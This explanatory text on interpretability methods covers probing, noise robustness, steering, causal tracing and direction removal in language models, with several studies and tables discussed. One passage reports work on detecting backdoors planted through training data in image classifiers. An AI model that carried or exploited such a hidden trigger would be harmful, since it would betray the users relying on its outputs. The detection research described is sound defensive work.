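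The researcher then trains a new probe for every copy and layer, using the same split and fitting method each time, and calculates σ* from the margins after dividing the hidden states by their RMS. The results should include the spread of the hidden states along the probe's direction, since post-training may change the shape of their distribution as well as its scale.

The two copies also need to be matched on clean accuracy. One way is to use the halfway threshold described earlier. Another is to plot σ* against clean accuracy for every layer and compare the copies where their accuracy is equal. Keeping only the sentences that both probes classify correctly discards the negative margins, which makes both copies look more robust than they are.

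Each stage also needs a control copy that trains for the same number of steps on ordinary text. Without it, we can't tell whether a change after preference training came from the preferences or would have followed any further training. In the three-corpus experiment, even the copy trained on Darwin had two more fragile layers than the checkpoint it started from.

The hardest requirement is repeating the training runs. The sample size for a claim about a training method is the number of runs, however many sentences or layers each run provides. If σ* varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.25, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 would require about seven runs per condition. The real variation between runs is unknown, so a small pilot should measure it first. Runs like those in the three-corpus experiment are small enough to repeat on a laptop. Published assistants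 usually come from a single run of each training stage, so comparing them can suggest a difference but not establish its cause.

In the note on calibrating interpretability methods, Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating the smallest detectable effect before a large run and saving the results for every item. In one case, saved data showed that repeating an experiment on Llama would have been futile at any feasible sample size, because the outcome was already at its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson also advises putting an interval around the difference between two conditions instead of testing each one separately against a threshold. For fine-tuned models, it makes sense to save the LoRA matrices too, since they are small and allow a later reanalysis to use the same models.

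## Whether the model uses the property

Critical noise can't show whether a model uses a property, because in Reblitz-Richardson's procedure the noisy vectors go only to the probe. Deleting every layer after layer 7, or giving those layers random weights, wouldn't change the critical noise at layer 7.

To test the model itself, the researcher has to change the hidden states while the model runs, let the remaining layers compute with the changed values, and look at the output.

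### Intervening while the model runs

Moving the random noise into the running model isn't enough to test one property. Suppose the output is a single number, such as the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". A small disturbance **δ** at one layer changes this number by approximately

change in output ≈ **g** · **δ**

where **g** is the gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to each entry of the hidden state. Isotropic noise of strength σ typically changes the output by σ‖**g**‖, whatever the probe's direction. Hardly any of the noise lies along that direction, so if the answer changes, the property is probably not the reason.

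A push straight along the probe's direction is more informative. Researchers call this *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states during the forward pass (the model's run from input to output). Compared with a random push of the same length, its effect is typically larger by a factor of

√d × cos θ

where d is the number of entries and θ is the angle between **g** and the probe's weight vector. With 2,048 entries, a cosine of 0.1 makes the probe's direction about 4.5 times as influential as a typical random one. If the factor is close to 1, the output depends no more on the probe's direction than on any other.

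A full test takes six steps:

1. Train a probe on clean hidden states and scale its weight vector to length 1.
2. Choose several push lengths, as multiples of the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, since activation scale differs between layers.
3. Run new sentences through the model and add the vector at the chosen layer, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the probe reads an average over tokens, add the same vector to every token, which moves the average by exactly that vector.
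4. Record the output and the score of a second probe at a later layer, trained on clean hidden states.
5. Repeat with at least 20 random directions of equal length. A harder control uses the difference between the averages of two randomly chosen groups of sentences, because the hidden states really do vary in such directions.
6. Ask unrelated questions under the same pushes, to check that the model still works.

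The downstream probe in step 4 shows whether the push reached the later layers, but not whether the model used it. A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, even in the untrained networks of Rubin and colleagues, which have not learned to use it. In a further test on such networks, with added vectors eight times the typical activation length, the probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Without an added vector, it did so 11.5% and 10.9% of the time.

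Steering shows that changing the hidden states along a direction can affect the output, but it may push them to values that ordinary text never produces. Removing the direction tests whether the model relies on the variation already present along it. The researcher sets every hidden state's component along **ŵ** to its average value and checks whether the model's answers still differ between the two kinds of sentence. If the hidden states contain several copies of the property, removing one may not change the answers.

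### Walking Noise and APEX

Two existing methods add noise to a running network and examine its output. Borras and colleagues developed one of them, Walking Noise, for chips that use less energy by allowing some noise in their calculations. Engineers want to know which layers of a network can tolerate that noise. The method adds noise to one layer at a time and measures the network's accuracy on its task. A layer's midpoint noise level is the level at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance. For a classifier with ten equally common classes and 90% accuracy without noise, the midpoint is where accuracy reaches 50%.

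Borras and colleagues tested both additive and multiplicative noise. Multiplicative noise changes each number in proportion to its size, which avoids the problem of activation scales differing between layers. With either type, Walking Noise measures performance on the whole task, so a low midpoint shows that a layer is important but not which property is involved.

In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) add Gaussian noise after every layer of an image classifier, run the same image through it 1,000 times (100 for the large ImageNet dataset), and count how often it predicts each class. An image's *escape noise* is the lowest noise level at which the classifier predicts the image's original class in no more than half of the runs. Much stronger noise is needed before the output stops depending on the input, although Reblitz-Richardson describes escape noise as the level where this happens.

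When the noise is weak, the result depends on the image. A typical picture of a horse kept its label at σ = 0.2, while the prediction for an unusual one shifted towards "bird" or "airplane" sooner. Ren and colleagues also trained classifiers on data with some random labels. Classifiers trained with a larger share of random labels had lower average escape noise, meaning their predictions were less stable. Adding noise to the input images or the weights instead showed no such consistent trend.

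When the noise is strong, the image no longer matters. Ren and colleagues proved this for networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer's activation then has the form

σ**v** + **r**

where **v** depends only on the noise and the network's weights, and **r** depends on the image but stays below a fixed size. As σ grows, the first term swamps the second. The predictions that remain reveal the network's own bias. In ordinary classifiers they were spread over many classes, but in models with a backdoor (a hidden trigger, planted through the training data, that forces a chosen class) nearly all of them fell on the attacker's class. A backdoored vision transformer behaved less neatly, with predictions that first concentrated on that class and then partly spread out again.

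The proof doesn't cover language models, which rescale their hidden states between layers, but the practical risk is similar. A model under heavy noise may give the same default answer whatever the question. If that default is "No" and most of the correct answers are "No", the model will look robust even though its answers no longer depend on the question. The test set should therefore have equal numbers of each correct answer.

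### Regions where the output barely changes

A small push can also have no effect because the later layers absorb it. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last token's hidden state after the first layer for two different prompts. They moved from one state to the other along a straight line and measured how far the model's final hidden state had moved at each of 50 evenly spaced points.

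One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" replacing "very". The output stayed nearly constant at first, changed sharply partway between the two prompts, and then stayed nearly constant again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches *stable regions*. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed gradually, which suggests that both prompts lay in the same region.

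They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while in untrained models the change was almost linear. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma models did not.

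A linear probe could not have revealed this pattern, because its score changes at a constant rate along a straight line. The measurement is also unaffected by activation scale, since a point 30% of the way between two hidden states is still 30% of the way if both double in length. It is therefore better evidence than raw critical noise that a model's tolerance of disturbances changes during training. However, it measures how the model's whole output changes as one hidden state is moved towards another real one, and random noise may have a different effect.

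Steering with a single push length can mislead when the activations are in a stable region, so it helps to try several. The gradient **g** is close to zero in such a region, so a short push does almost nothing even if a longer one in the same direction would change the answer.

### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) gives the clearest case of a decodable property that doesn't affect an answer. It compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, describing each event in several ways, including one sympathetic and one condemning version. The study measured the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" when the model judged the action, and trained probes to tell the two framings apart.

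| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift in the Yes–No score | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| 95% interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |

These scores are logarithms of odds, so a shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by almost 200,000. In the pretrained model, the framing had no measurable effect, although a probe could detect the framing nearly as well there.

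Interventions on the instruction-tuned model support the claim that it uses the framing. At layer 20, removing four directions that carried the difference between framings shrank the shift by 82%, while removing random sets of four shrank it by at most 23% in 20 attempts. The four directions had first been made perpendicular to the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" in the output. Disabling ten selected attention heads cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while disabling ten random heads had no consistent effect.

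The evidence about the pretrained model is weaker, because it consists of an answer that didn't change. Judging by the intervals in the table, the shift varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in the pretrained model and 14 in the tuned one, so the pretrained model's Yes–No score barely responded to the rewriting in either direction. One of the study's tests copies the hidden state from one framing into a run on the other and calculates how much of the natural gap between their scores this recovers. The study applied this test only to dilemmas with a gap of at least 2, and hardly any would qualify in the pretrained model.

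A pretrained model may not treat the end of the prompt as a question that calls for a verdict. It could still use the framing to continue the text, for instance by writing a kinder next sentence about the character. The result therefore supports the claim that the model doesn't use the framing for this Yes–No answer, but not the claim that it doesn't use the framing at all. A positive control, such as a simple factual question about the story that does move the pretrained model's score, would help to separate these two claims.

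### Steering against false answers

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a direction that predicts a false answer can also correct it. They asked 500 trivia questions of seven models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. They then took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it at the layer where the probe worked best, just before the model began its answer. None of the six strengths they tried, three positive and three negative, turned a wrong answer into a right one in any model.

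Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction has no causal role or the intervention was badly tuned. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, so the direction may have been poorly estimated.

The test is also demanding, because steering can turn a wrong answer into a right one only if the model has stored the correct fact. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly and probably lacked the facts for most of the others. A direction that encodes "this answer is likely to be wrong" contains no information about which answer is right. A fairer test would measure whether steering makes the model less confident or more likely to output "I don't know".

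A result of exactly zero is surprising. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total, so steering all of them at six strengths would make more than 14,000 attempts. If steering had often changed the answers, it should have produced a few correct ones by luck, at least in Qwen2.5-7B, which already answered 64% of the questions correctly. The steering may have been too weak to change many answers, or strong enough to ruin them. A study should report how many answers changed and how many correct ones became wrong, to distinguish these cases.

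### Steering that changes moral answers

The broadest evidence on the other side comes from Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half pretrained and half instruction-tuned. For each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), they averaged the hidden states of about 200 scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. They then added the resulting direction while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values.

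In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for that concern rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Performance on a general knowledge test held up at relative strengths of up to 0.20, so the shifts aren't just a result of steering damaging the model.

The straight-line response is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range. A random direction could also produce a straight line, with a slope equally likely to be positive or negative. Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the best response for each model, which makes a positive slope easier to find. Comparing the size of the slope with the slopes for random directions is therefore a stronger test than the count of 68. The effects on other questionnaires support a real link, because steering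 also moved political ideology in the way moral psychology predicts, with loyalty, authority and sanctity going together with conservatism.

These results limit how far the Gemma finding generalises. Pretrained models responded to steering along moral directions, so instruction tuning isn't always needed to connect such directions to the answers. The effect of tuning also depended on the model family. Averaged over the five concerns, instruction tuning raised the response per unit of steering from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but reduced it by a factor of two to four in the four Qwen models.

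Yu and colleagues showed that artificially shifting a model's activations can change its answer, while the Gemma study measured whether natural differences between texts do. A model's answers could change under an artificial shift without depending on the differences found in ordinary text. The best evidence that a model uses a decodable property therefore comes from removing the natural variation in that property, as in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where removing variation along random directions had much less effect.

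Even there, the property may be broader than morality. The framing direction in the tuned Gemma model lined up with the output directions for eight evaluative pairs, including "good" and "bad" and "true" and "false", and for "Yes" and "No". It lined up little with those for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". This fits Liga and colleagues' finding that one direction shifted moral and non-moral judgements alike.

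### The best-decoded layer and the most influential layer

Reblitz-Richardson compared decoding with causal influence in OLMo-3 7B, using the same moral-word pairs for both. The causal measurement adapts *causal tracing*, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Causal tracing adds noise to the model's representation of the input, restores the clean hidden state at one place, and measures how much of the original output returns.

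| Training step | Best-decoded layer | Most influential layer | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 705,000 | 19 | 5 | 7.84 |
| 1,414,000 | 10 | 0 | 7.95 |

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model stores moral information in its middle layers and uses it in early ones, but calls the comparison uncontrolled and doesn't present it as validated. Because so many layers have close to 100% probe accuracy, which one scores best depends on the probe's random starting weights. The choice of layer 19 also comes from a different checkpoint, at step 668,000. The causal experiment had no specificity control, so it didn't rule out a similar effect on non-moral sentences, which would mean that the early layers matter for everything.

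We should expect a high effect at layer 0 for almost any property, because a change there passes through every later layer. If the restored tokens are the ones that received the noise, restoring them at layer 0 also repairs most of the damage before the model has done much with it. Information in a transformer flows from early layers to late ones, so the effect can't come from the model computing something in layer 10 and then using it in layer 0 for the same token.

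A better comparison would plot probe accuracy and causal effect for every layer, and subtract the effect measured on matched non-moral pairs. The probe and the tracer would also have to use the same checkpoint.

### Models that recognise the noise

A model's answers under noise are also harder to interpret because the model may respond to the noise itself. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues showed four models two sentences, disturbed the activations of one sentence, and asked which one had been disturbed. With enough noise, all four models were right about 80% of the time or more, compared with 50% for guessing, and both Qwen3 models reached 100%.

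When Fornasiere and colleagues asked an easy question instead, such as which sentence was about animals, the models answered correctly at least 95% of the time up to a certain noise level. This shows that they weren't simply choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. The table gives the lowest noise level the models could locate and the level at which their accuracy on the easy questions began to fall.

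| Model | Noise becomes detectable (σ) | Ordinary answers suffer (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.01 | 0.66 |

These values aren't comparable with critical noise at a single layer, because the noise entered at two places in every layer. They are also in raw units, with no correction for activation scale.

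Fornasiere and colleagues also tested dropout, which sets random entries to zero, and found that one model, Qwen3-32B, could distinguish it from Gaussian noise to some extent. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter", the model chose "jitter" for up to 89.6% of the sentences with Gaussian noise. When the labels were "dropout" and "noise", it mostly chose "dropout" and identified the noise correctly in at most 15.5% of cases.

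If a model judges an action more harshly when noise disturbs the sentence describing it, the noise may have damaged the moral information, or the model may be reacting to a sentence that seems abnormal. Applying the same noise to neutral sentences and asking unrelated questions about the moral ones helps separate these explanations. The noise should also be too weak to make the model's ordinary answers worse. Llama-3.1-8B has almost no range of noise levels that it can detect while still answering normally.

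### Combining the three tests

Whether a property is decodable, whether it is robust to noise and whether the model uses it are separate questions, and each needs its own test. The study of OLMo-3 7B comes closest to testing all three for one property, but it reports critical noise in raw units and its causal test lacks controls. The first row of the table lists the tests, and the other rows give possible explanations for each combination of results.

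| Decodable | Robust | Used | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Test:* a new probe beats surface baselines on held-out sentences | *Test:* RMS-normalised σ* is high compared with another layer or checkpoint | *Test:* steering or removal changes the output more than random directions of equal length do | |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The hidden states separate the classes widely, and the output depends on the difference |
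| Yes | Yes | No | The model carries the information but doesn't need it for this output |
| Yes | No | Yes | Later layers amplify a small difference |
| Yes | No | No | The property leaves a faint trace, perhaps as a by-product of something else |
| No | Undefined | Yes, when the researcher copies whole hidden states between paired sentences | The model uses the property in a form that a linear probe can't read |
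| No | Undefined | No | There is no evidence that this layer represents the property |
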